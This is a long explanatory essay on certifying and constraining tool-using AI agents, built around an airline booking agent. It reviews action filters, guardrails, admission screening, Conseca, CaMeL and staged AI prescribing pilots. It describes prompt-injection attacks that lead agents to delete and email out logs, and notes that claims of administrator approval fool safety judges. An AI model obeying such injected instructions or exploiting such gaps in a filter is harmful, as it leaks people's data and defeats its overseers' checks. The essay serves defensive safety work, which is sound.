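|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 8.6% | 0% |

With exports blocked, each look-up carries a risk of only 1%, but the total risk rises to 8.6% if the agent can make nine look-ups. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) identifies this weakness in a common type of filter, which limits the risk of each action but not the total. The recursion avoids the problem by carrying the risk forward from one call to the next.

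### Allowing for limited logs

The airline doesn't know the true fault rate and has to estimate it from logs. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 look-ups, ten of which returned a whole passenger list. The estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher. Baheri and Wei therefore put a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the probabilities that the logs do not rule out, and take the worst case over that set as well:

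V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted calls *a*, and over *q* in the confidence set, of Σ q(s′) × V̄ₖ₋₁(s′)

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of model as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and an adversary chooses the probabilities. Their filter for such games permits every safe way of acting and no unsafe one. They estimate the probabilities by sampling from a simulator, whereas Baheri and Wei use ordinary logs.

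The size of a confidence set depends on the number of records *n*, the number of results *m* that the call could have, the number *R* of uncertain state-and-call pairs, and the accepted chance of error δ:

β = √((2/n) × ln((2^m − 2) × R/δ))

The adversary may move up to β/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most dangerous ones. For the look-up tool, *n* is 1,000, *m* is 2, *R* is 1 and δ is 5%, so β/2 is about 4.3 percentage points. The worst plausible fault rate is then 5.3% instead of 1%. With exports blocked, the bound for ten calls rises from 8.6% to 39%. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, the bound would be 12%.

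Shrinking the allowance for a single look-up to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million records, although sharper formulas would need fewer. A strict certificate therefore has to rely mainly on cutting off every path to harm. If the filter blocks all messages from an exposed agent, the bound is zero whatever the fault rate, and the airline needs no statistics. The airline must still know every result that each call could have, because the guarantee fails if it overlooks one. Listing impossible results makes the bound looser than necessary.

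Logs are not a random sample, because what an agent does next depends on what has just happened. To account for this, Baheri and Wei decide in advance how many records to use for each call in each state, then use exactly that many, starting from the first. If the logs contain too few, the confidence set includes every probability, so the calculation uses the worst result the call could have. The logs therefore need to cover normal work but don't have to contain any failures.

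### Choosing what to block

A filter that permits only halting has zero risk but is useless. To find a useful one, Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound falls below a chosen risk budget. It gives priority to forbidding calls when doing so reduces the risk a lot and a reference agent seldom makes them in its normal work. Where possible, it also keeps the task's goal reachable. The algorithm always finds a filter within the budget, though not necessarily the least restrictive one.

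The airline can use the same logs to design the filter and to certify it, unlike a developer who reuses old test tasks. This works because the confidence sets describe how the tools respond, so they hold for every filter at once.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first checked the certificate on a grid of 49 squares, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to travel between opposite corners within 16 moves while avoiding a harmful block of nine squares in the middle, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Without a filter, the worst controller was almost certain to reach the block. The algorithm used 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10% to build a filter with a certified risk of 7.2%. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9%, so the certificate was correct but overstated the risk eightfold.

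The filter was so cautious that it forbade about half of all moves. It would have forbidden about a quarter if the method had been able to use every record instead of a fixed number. More data also tightened the bound for this filter, from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. Baheri and Wei then drew 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes and built a new filter from each. The true risk was below both the certificate and the budget every time.

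A second environment simulates an agent working with files. The agent's task is to change a production file after getting confirmation. The agent causes harm if it gives itself access to the production directory before confirmation and then writes or deletes something there, or if it deletes files elsewhere and then sends data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and tested each against an adversary that looks for the most harmful calls the filter permits.

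| Filter | Certified risk | Adversary's chance of causing harm | State-and-call pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the logged probabilities | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids calls seen fewer than ten times | No certificate | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The filter that relied on its logs had no record of the dangerous calls, so it gave their harmful results a probability of zero and allowed the calls. An airline makes the same mistake if it treats 3,000 clean tests of expected tasks as evidence about the tour leader's request. Baheri and Wei's filter also had no record of the dangerous calls, but it treated their results as unknown and blocked the calls.

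They then tested this filter on seven controllers: the scripted agent, and three small open language models from 2024 (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) at two randomness settings each. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Depending on the controller, between 0% and 84.7% of episodes ended in harm without the filter, compared with none of the 1,050 episodes with it.

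Without a filter, the largest model followed the hidden instructions in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter stopped all of these attacks and left the model's task completion rate unchanged at 55.3%. A mid-sized model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because it kept trying to give itself access before asking for confirmation, and then asked once the filter refused. One version of the smallest model always started with a forbidden call and never finished the task.

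Seven controllers caused no harm in 150 episodes each, which is modest evidence on its own, since 150 clean runs only bound a controller's harm rate at 2%. The adversary is a harder test than any of the seven, because it doesn't have to find the most harmful route. But Baheri and Wei built both environments, with facts that describe them fully, so the results don't show how well an engineer could choose facts for a real booking system.

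### Why the bound holds for unexpected tasks

Baheri and Wei define a controller as any rule that chooses the next call, possibly at random, based on the full history of the conversation, including the user's request. The worst-case calculation therefore already covers both an agent that answers a question about departure times and the same agent obeying the tour leader.

For an agent limited to *T* calls per task, this gives

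h(g) ≤ V̄_T(start) for every task *g*

This is the any-task claim, with a stated confidence that comes from the logs. The airline no longer needs to know what share of tasks are unexpected or how often those end in harm. It can also replace the language model without recalculating anything, as long as the tools, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same. With an ordinary certificate, replacing the model would require thousands of new tests.

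The two kinds of bound aren't directly comparable. A certified worst case of 7.2% would allow 7,200 harmful outcomes a month, but only if every customer's task led the agent to make the most dangerous permitted calls. Ordinary customers' tasks would lead to far fewer. The airline could therefore publish a worst-case bound for any task alongside a much lower average for expected tasks.

### What users can still change

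Users are part of the system that responds to the agent, so their replies affect the transition probabilities. In the file environment, each read obtained confirmation with a probability of 0.5, but real people are less uniform. Suppose the airline's agent opens another person's booking only after the customer enters a code sent to that person's email address. In the logs, people with no right to the booking might enter a valid code once in a thousand attempts, but a thief with access to the mailbox will do it every time. A new kind of user can therefore invalidate the certificate, even though a request alone cannot.

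The agent's wording can also affect customers' replies. If one model writes more persuasive confirmation requests than another, its customers will agree more often, so the system no longer responds in the same way to every model. The airline can avoid both problems by assuming that a customer may give any reply with any probability. The bound then holds for all users, but the filter must block everything that a dishonest or careless "yes" could make harmful.

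Careless confirmation is a problem even when the certificate is correct. A customer who wants to remove one traveller may absent-mindedly confirm cancelling the whole party's trip. If the rules allow that cancellation, it will not count as harm under the certificate.

People readily approve harmful actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, but real users approve 97% of the agent's prompts. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing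 the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Approval prompts often don't give users enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

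An action can also look harmless on its own but complete something forbidden. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, and the permission prompt doesn't describe what is in the file.

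They asked 80 volunteers to judge such requests. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe ones with an ordinary prompt, and 24% with an interface that stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. With a plain log of the same facts in time order, they approved 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the better interface could be due to chance. Since people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the better interface, an airline should not let the filter treat a confirmation as proof that an action is harmless.

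### Harms that the facts leave out

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A filter of this kind needs a model of its surroundings and a safety rule that software can check, and an agent built on a language model typically has neither. Baheri and Wei address this by having an engineer supply the facts and the possible results of each call, but the certificate then doesn't cover harms that those facts leave out. A filter that tracks logins, purchases and deleted files would have let Claude submit its invented witness statement to the Philadelphia police, because it would not have tracked whether the statement was true.

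The filter must also remember facts from earlier tasks when the danger carries over from one task to the next. A traveller who changes the contact address on a group booking and asks for the full itinerary a day later breaks no rule on either day. To block the second request, the filter needs to remember the recent address change.

Baheri and Wei offer a test for missing facts. If the facts are complete, the result of a call should not depend on what happened before the current state, and software can look for such dependence in the logs. When they deleted the confirmation fact from the file environment, the test found a problem in four of the seven state-and-call pairs it could check. But a clean result is weak evidence that the facts are complete. If the probabilities of the next result can differ by η between two conversations with identical facts, the bound for a task of T calls rises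 by up to Tη/2. For a ten-call task, keeping that increase below 0.1 percentage points requires an η of at most 0.0002. The test could not have detected a difference that small in the file environment, where differences as large as 0.2 could arise by chance.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a filter can enforce a safety rule without blocking any compliant sequence of actions only if it can recognise violations from the facts available to it. A filter can enforce a cap on daily refunds this way because it can add up the amounts. The rule "never email personal data to a stranger" depends on whether a message contains personal data, which the filter can't measure exactly and needs another model to judge. A filter also can't enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a receipt", because it must decide whether to allow the payment before anyone knows whether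 a receipt will follow.

If a judge misses 5% of harmful messages and its misses are independent, an agent that tries ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Judges are also easy to mislead. When Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to harmful instructions, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The airline avoided this weakness by treating every message from an exposed agent as a leak, but this blocked many harmless messages.

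### The cost to harmless tasks

The choice of expected tasks still affects how useful the agent is, because Baheri and Wei's algorithm forbids calls that those tasks don't need in preference to calls that they do. The scripted agent in the file environment still succeeded 99% of the time, but the filter had been designed around its task. The filter that blocks messages from an exposed agent will do so even when the airline's duty manager has a good reason to send a passenger list to the coach company. An engineer could add a fact for authorised recipients, but somebody would first have to identify the coach company as one.

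Other experiments show that blocking actions can lower task scores. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for τ²-Bench that blocks a change unless a hand-written table contains a sufficiently reliable way to undo it. The researchers tested it with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, and average scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, the filter raised the scores of four weaker models but lowered the strongest model's score from 0.66 to 0.54. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the filter may still have been worth using in some of the other ten combinations.

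Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a strict filter. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the filter blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, five attacks succeeded only when the filter was on. Baheri and Wei's bound allows for such reactions because it treats the agent and its response to refusals as a single controller. The bound does not cover success rates, so the airline would have to measure them with the filter running.

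### Rules from hazard analysis and verified plans

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, start from the people an agent could hurt, whom an engineer starting from the list of tools may overlook. They use a hazard analysis method from aviation and automated driving to list everyone the agent affects, what each person values, how they could lose it, and which agent behaviour would cause that loss. They then turn each serious loss into a rule about tools or data.

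Their example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and tells the user's colleagues why. The analysis leads to a rule that event details must not reach people who aren't attending, and another that every attendee must be told about a change. Software outside the agent would enforce such rules by blocking some data flows, requiring others, allowing safe ones and asking the user about the rest. For the airline, the same analysis would start with the other passengers on the flight and soon consider the passenger list.

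Doshi and colleagues checked a model of the calendar agent with Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but found none with them. This result depends on correct labels for which data is private and which tools can send it out, and it covers only the modelled tools and sequences up to that length. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. Where the rules send a doubtful case to the user, the guarantee again depends on the user's answer.

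In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the loss of usefulness by checking a plan before the agent acts. A language model writes a plan for the user's request in a restricted programming language. A verification program then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the model revises the plan, up to eight times. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can use the plan to find another way to continue. Because the system writes a new plan for each request, it can adapt to tasks that a fixed filter would obstruct.

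Soteria had no rule violations on 207 tasks with four models. No alternative avoided violations on more than 93% of the tasks in any set, even counting tasks it didn't complete. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88% of airline tasks, compared with 56% under the best alternative. The advantage may be smaller with fewer revisions. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three revisions, Soteria averaged 51% and a simpler rule-based monitor 48%, a difference within the margin of error. Soteria needed its own monitor to prevent every violation, since plan checking alone still left 10 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 24 with Gemini 3 Flash.

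The guarantee assumes that the tools work as described, and it covers only the written rules. He and colleagues wrote 24 rules for the airline tasks. The airline policy in τ²-Bench requires the customer's consent to a change, but none of the rules does, because the monitor has access to tool calls and not to what the customer said. No rule checks that a booking belongs to the person asking to cancel it, so an agent could follow all 24 and still cancel a stranger's trip. The rules for the retail tasks do check that an order belongs to the customer, so adding the same check for bookings should be easy.

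## Restricting the deployment to the tasks that were certified

An action filter limits what the airline's agent can do once it has accepted a strange request. The airline can also narrow the deployment so that the agent accepts fewer such requests or lacks the means to do harm when it accepts one.

The airline can restrict the deployment in six ways, listed from firmest to weakest: remove tools and permissions, limit amounts and recipients, check each tool call against coded rules, screen tasks before the agent starts, give the model instructions in its system prompt (the standing text it reads before every conversation), or publish terms of use. Limits on tools, amounts and calls hold however a customer words a request. Screening, instructions and terms of use work only if a model or a person interprets the words correctly.

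### Removing tools and limiting amounts

If the airline removes the bulk export, the agent will not export the passenger list, however the tour leader words the request. The airline has to withdraw the permission as well as hide the tool from the model. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a read-only policy for an agent whose login can still change records. Their proposal for financial agents requires the agent's profile to record this conflict.

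Users can sometimes use an agent's remaining tools to get what a missing tool would have given them. For example, someone with forty booking references could ask about them one at a time and collect forty travellers' details. The airline could prevent this by letting the agent open only the logged-in customer's bookings, but people who manage an elderly parent's trips would then have to phone the airline.

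A cap of $200 on each refund limits the cost of a mistake. A family of three could still get $600 by asking for each traveller's refund separately, even if they weren't trying to evade the cap, so it should apply to the total for a booking. Customers who are owed more than the cap must wait for staff. The cap also does little to lower the harm rate, because that rate doesn't depend on the size of a refund.

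The airline could also let the agent send messages only to addresses that have been on the booking for at least a week. This would block the tour leader's message. It would also prevent the agent from sending an itinerary to a traveller who changed the contact address the day before, or from writing to the new address of a customer who has just lost access to an old email account.

A developer can unintentionally split a task by dividing the work among several agents. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No agent has permission for the whole action, but together they carry it out. The researchers would therefore list the combined action in the profile and test the system as a whole.

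### Rules that code can check

A symbolic guardrail is ordinary code that allows or blocks a tool call by fixed logic, without a model judging the case. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such code can enforce, starting with a review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. In 61% of them, the designers gave the agent no safety rules and relied on its common sense. In another 24%, they gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven stated rules precise enough to check.

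The researchers then examined the rules of two of these seven, τ²-Bench's airline tasks and a benchmark for in-car voice assistants. They added a medical-records assistant, for which language models generated the rules. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), including 42 of the airline's 51. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking that the person cancelling a ticket owns it, or showing a fixed confirmation screen instead of leaving confirmation to the model.

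Finally, they ran agents with and without the guardrails. In both cases, the agents had the full rules in their system prompts.

| Tasks and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
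| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When a simulated user tried to get the medical-records assistant to break a rule, it did so in 62% of runs. That figure rose to 78% when the assistant had generic web-request tools instead of one tool for each operation. With the guardrails on, it broke no enforceable rule in any run, in any setting. This was guaranteed, because the same code defines a violation and blocks it.

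The rise in completed tasks is more informative. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking a call helps because the agent learns the reason and can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. But with only 50 airline tasks, the gains there could be due to chance, and the undo-based filter described earlier lowered its strongest model's score on airline tasks. An airline can hope that simple rules won't make its agent less useful, but it shouldn't count on an improvement.

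Rephrasing a request has no effect on code that compares the customer's ID with the one on the ticket. But in Hong and colleagues' version, the agent supplies the customer's ID, so an agent that copied the ID from the booking would pass the check no matter who made the request. The airline should take the ID from the customer's login instead.

One of the airline rules that code can't enforce is a ban on offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, because deciding what counts as asking requires interpreting the message. Hong and colleagues mention a cruder rule that code could enforce, which is to block the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This would deny compensation to a customer who wrote "you owe me for the hotel", while a customer who had learned the required word from an online forum could unblock the tools immediately.

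The survey by Hong and colleagues covered 25 benchmarks for agents built for one domain and 55 for general-purpose agents. Five benchmarks had checkable rules for an agent's behaviour across tasks, and all five were for single-domain agents. An airline agent has a known job and a short list of tools, so developers can work through what each tool must never do. An agent that controls a keyboard and mouse has a "click" tool that can do almost anything. Hong and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents remain too risky for many commercial uses. However, their survey counted the rules researchers wrote and did not measure the harm agents caused, so it supports the narrower conclusion that restricting an agent to one domain makes it much easier to write rules that code can enforce.

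### Screening tasks before the agent starts

An admission filter accepts or rejects a task before the agent starts on it. The airline might use a small language model that matches each request to one of the four certified classes and sends everything else to staff. The filter can make two kinds of mistake: admitting an unexpected task or rejecting an expected one. As before, ε is the share of tasks that are unexpected. Let *m* be the share of those that the filter misses and *f* the share of expected tasks that it rejects. Among the tasks it admits, the share that are unexpected is

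ε′ = εm / (εm + (1 − ε)(1 − f))

Suppose that 1% of tasks are unexpected, and that the filter admits 10% of those and rejects 5% of expected tasks. Out of 100,000 tasks a month, it admits 94,050 expected tasks and 100 unexpected ones, so about 0.11% of the agent's tasks are unexpected. In the worst case, all 100 end in harm. The certificate allows another 99 harmful outcomes among the 99,000 expected tasks, and the filter may admit all the tasks that cause them. The worst-case total is 199 harmful outcomes in 94,150 tasks, or about 0.2%, compared with 1.1% without the filter.

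The burden falls mostly on ordinary customers. The filter rejects 5,850 tasks a month, and the agent could have handled 4,950 of them. At ten minutes each, those 4,950 would take staff 825 hours, the work of about five full-time employees.

The bound depends heavily on the miss rate.

| Unexpected tasks that the filter misses | Unexpected share of admitted tasks | Worst-case harm rate |
|---|---|---|
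| 0% | 0% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 0.53% | 0.63% |
| 100% | 1.05% | 1.16% |

A filter that misses every unexpected task is slightly worse than none, because it removes only expected tasks.

### What gets past the filter

The airline can't measure the filter's miss rate by testing it on requests its own staff invent. A team that writes 200 out-of-scope requests will think of poems, homework and stock tips, and a filter that catches 90% of those may catch far fewer of the requests nobody thought of. If the team had thought of the tour leader's request, it could have tested the agent on it.

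A better method is to hide some real kinds of task while setting up the filter, and then see whether the filter rejects them. In the airline's log, 30 tasks are each the only one of their kind. If a filter built without them admits three, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but with so few tasks the 95% upper bound is about 24%. The worst-case harm rate is then 0.36%. This test still relies on past customers' requests, so it may be a poor guide to how the filter will handle new kinds of request caused by a strike or a new route.

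Tasks that get past the filter may also be more dangerous than those it stops. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 unexpected tasks are plainly off-topic and 1% of them would end in harm, while the other 100 look like normal airline business and 60% of them would end in harm. A filter that rejects the 900 and admits the 100 has a miss rate of 10%, but it prevents only 9 of the 69 harmful outcomes. Applying the original average harm rate of 6.9% to the 100 admitted tasks would predict about seven harmful outcomes instead of 60. The 0.2% bound still holds because it assumes that every admitted unexpected task ends in harm, but any less cautious estimate must use the harm rate of the tasks that get through.

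Customers rejected by the filter will often rephrase their request and try again. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a customer who tries three wordings has a 27% chance. If everyone with an unexpected task did this, the worst-case harm rate would be 0.39%. The airline can limit this by passing a rejected customer to a person and treating later attempts as the same task.

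Splitting a request across messages also gets it past a filter that checks only the opening message. The tour leader might first ask when the flight lands, which is an expected task, and then add "and let everyone on it know about the coach". The filter therefore has to check every new goal together with the customer's earlier requests.

The goal-checking method of Suresh Babu and Shukla could form part of such a filter. It shows the agent only the next tool that the customer's apparent goal requires. But the method chooses from goals described in terms of the agent's tools, so it might match an unfamiliar request to the nearest known goal. The researchers' tests don't show how often it would miss a goal that nobody had described.

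### Relying on the agent or the customer

Hsu and colleagues propose that an agent should recognise when it has left the domain in which its institution assessed it, and then halt, refuse or escalate to a person, as its profile specifies. For example, a market research agent should refuse to act on margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money. The proposal also covers what the agent discovers during a task. An airline's agent might start an ordinary rebooking and then find that the traveller is a child flying alone, which an admission filter could not have detected.

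An airline's agent should usually escalate unexpected requests, since most people who make them have a legitimate need. Under the proposal, a claim about an agent's domain fails if the agent carries on after leaving that domain. The claim is testable because the tests include tasks near and beyond the boundary, but the draft doesn't establish how well agents can recognise that boundary. An agent may misjudge the very situations it needs to recognise as unfamiliar, so the airline shouldn't treat the agent's own judgement as a substitute for a separate filter.

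An instruction in the system prompt, such as "help only with the customer's own booking", takes little effort to add and works much of the time. It can fail without a deliberate attack. For example, a customer might write "for my booking, I need to know who is sitting next to me", which makes the request sound as if the rule allows it. In Hong and colleagues' study, the agents that broke rules in 20–78% of runs had those rules in their prompts. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

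Terms of use don't stop the agent from doing anything. They give the airline grounds to close an abuser's account and may affect who pays for the damage. A tour leader who never reads them can request a forbidden task without rephrasing it. Even if the terms forbid every task outside the four classes, ε stays at 1% until customers change what they ask for, so the certificate shouldn't count the ban as a safeguard.

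### Permissions written for each request

A fixed set of permissions has to cover everything the agent may ever need. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, instead give the agent a new set of permissions for each request. Their system, Conseca, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and background information that the developer trusts, such as a list of email addresses.
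2. It writes a policy that specifies which tools the agent may use for this request, what values it may give them, and why.
3. Ordinary code checks each action against the policy. If the policy forbids the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send messages from Alice's address to colleagues if the subject contains the word "urgent", but doesn't let it delete anything. The model that writes the policy never receives the contents of the emails, so a malicious email can't change the rules.

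Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox, whereas Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This was a small trial with an early prototype, but it suggests that a policy can be much more selective than a fixed ban with only a modest drop in completed tasks.

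CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a second model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools. A program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against security rules. An instruction in a booking note to forward the passenger list can't add a step to the plan. If the note changes a recipient's address, the program can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for hidden instructions, and completed about as many tasks as other agents. The guarantee depends on the program that runs the plan, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points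 out that plans use a restricted form of Python and that some of Python's features make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where data can flow.

Both systems protect the user's goal from third parties and treat the user's own words as trustworthy. If the goal is harmful, they may give the agent the permissions it needs to achieve it. For the tour leader, Conseca's model could write a policy that allows the export and messages to the team's addresses. The model might refuse if it recognised that passengers' details are private, but the protection would then depend on its judgement. In CaMeL, the plan would consist of an export and a message, both of which the user requested, so only a separate rule about passenger data would stop it.

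For the airline's certificate, these systems would therefore mainly reduce R(D), the harm rate on expected tasks, and would do much less to reduce R(N), the harm rate on unexpected tasks. The earlier table assigned one harmful outcome a month to flight status questions, and a policy that removed the cancellation tool for those questions would prevent most of that harm. The airline should set its own fixed rules first and let the request-based policy only remove permissions. Hong and colleagues make the related criticism that a model has to write the task-specific rules, so the airline again depends on a model's reliability.

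### Widening the scope in stages

One objection is that these restrictions remove the reason for having an agent. The airline's website could offer four buttons for status, rebooking, refunds and cancellations. People want an agent for the problems that don't fit a button, which a strict filter turns away. In the extreme case, an agent that couldn't change anything completed none of the office tasks.

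The objection has limited force for the airline. Its agent would still handle about 94% of tasks, including many that customers describe in ways no button allows for, and staff would handle the rest. The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because people value the variety of tasks it can handle.

A developer can also start with a narrow scope and widen it as evidence accumulates. The tasks that the filter rejects show what else customers want. The airline's filter collects about 900 unexpected tasks a month, and staff can note how each should end. If 200 a month concern travelling with pets, the airline can define a new class for them, test the agent on it and then admit it. To show that the harm rate for that class is below 0.1%, the airline needs 3,000 tests without harm. Collecting that many real pet requests would take 15 months, so it would probably have to use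 simulated customers as well.

Utah has tried a staged approach with AI that prescribes medicine. In January 2026, the state agreed to let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions without the usual decision by a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) restricts the system to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that are on a fixed list and that a clinician has already prescribed. The system can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance. Patients must prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. If a prescription database shows a newer dose, the case goes to a doctor. The company's exemption covers only the services in its proposal, which can be changed only by written amendment.

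Supervision loosens in three phases. A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a later agreement covering psychiatric medicines, with a company called Legion, sets pass marks for a similar process. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

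These pass marks would catch a common fault, but meeting them is weak evidence that rare faults are absent. A system could pass the second stage with nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.6%. Most disagreements may be harmless, but even if none of the 1,250 requests led to serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 0.24%, more than twice the airline's limit.

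Agreement rates also mean little if reviewers approve whatever they see. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and occasionally planting an incorrect proposal to see whether they catch it. The system blocks the planted action before it can do harm.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, doctors were still authorising every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and the company had rated the system's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" unlikely and that hard limits prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. The limit on controlled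 substances is meant to hold for anyone, while the broader safety claim is about the users the state expects.

The state's medical licensing board objected that it learned of the agreement only after it was made. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the board asked for the pilot's suspension in April 2026, and that the state replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter asking for the suspension, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state's reply is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't show that 250 patients are enough evidence to begin the second.

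Utah has since allowed an AI to issue first prescriptions as well as renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults. The system doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily after the system has issued them. Later, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

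Each of these pilots reduces supervision in stages while keeping the permitted tasks much the same. The state widened the range of tasks through new agreements with other companies, whose systems and medicines were different, so Doctronic's results provide little evidence about Nolla's safety. An airline that adds pet travel to its existing agent can reuse more of its evidence, such as tests of the identity check, but it still has to test the new requests.

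A pilot can also show that the original scope was too wide. In slides on the early Doctronic data, the State of Utah reported that the system was generally overcautious, but the listed changes to the pilot included removing one drug from those it could renew.

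## Monitoring whether the conditions still hold

Restricting the deployment reduces the number of unexpected tasks that reach the agent, but customers, tools and the agent itself can change after launch. The certificate's conditions may then fail without anyone noticing. A monitor is a process that checks live use for signs of such a failure. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller rounds of testing, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat expensive tests for every small update.

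### What the airline can watch

The airline can watch the mix of tasks, the agent's path through its tools, and the outcomes.

| Signal | What a change suggests | Earliest sign | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Customers want something different | When a request arrives | A class label for each task |
| Path through tools | The agent or a tool behaves differently | During a task | The names, order and results of tool calls |
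| Outcomes | The agent causes more harm | After the harm, sometimes weeks later | Booking changes, complaints and messages |

If the airline switches to a worse language model while customers ask for the same things, the agent's path may change even though the mix of tasks doesn't. A path can also look normal and still end in harm, as when the agent looks up a booking and cancels it for someone who had no right to ask. Monitoring outcomes reveals that harm only after it has happened.

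Privacy rules may prevent the airline from keeping conversations. It can still label each request on arrival, store the label and delete the text, and it can log tool calls without passengers' names. The booking database will show most unauthorised cancellations, but the airline will find few leaks without the messages. It can also count complaints, but many customers never notice a leak or don't bother to report it.

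### A test that allows constant checking

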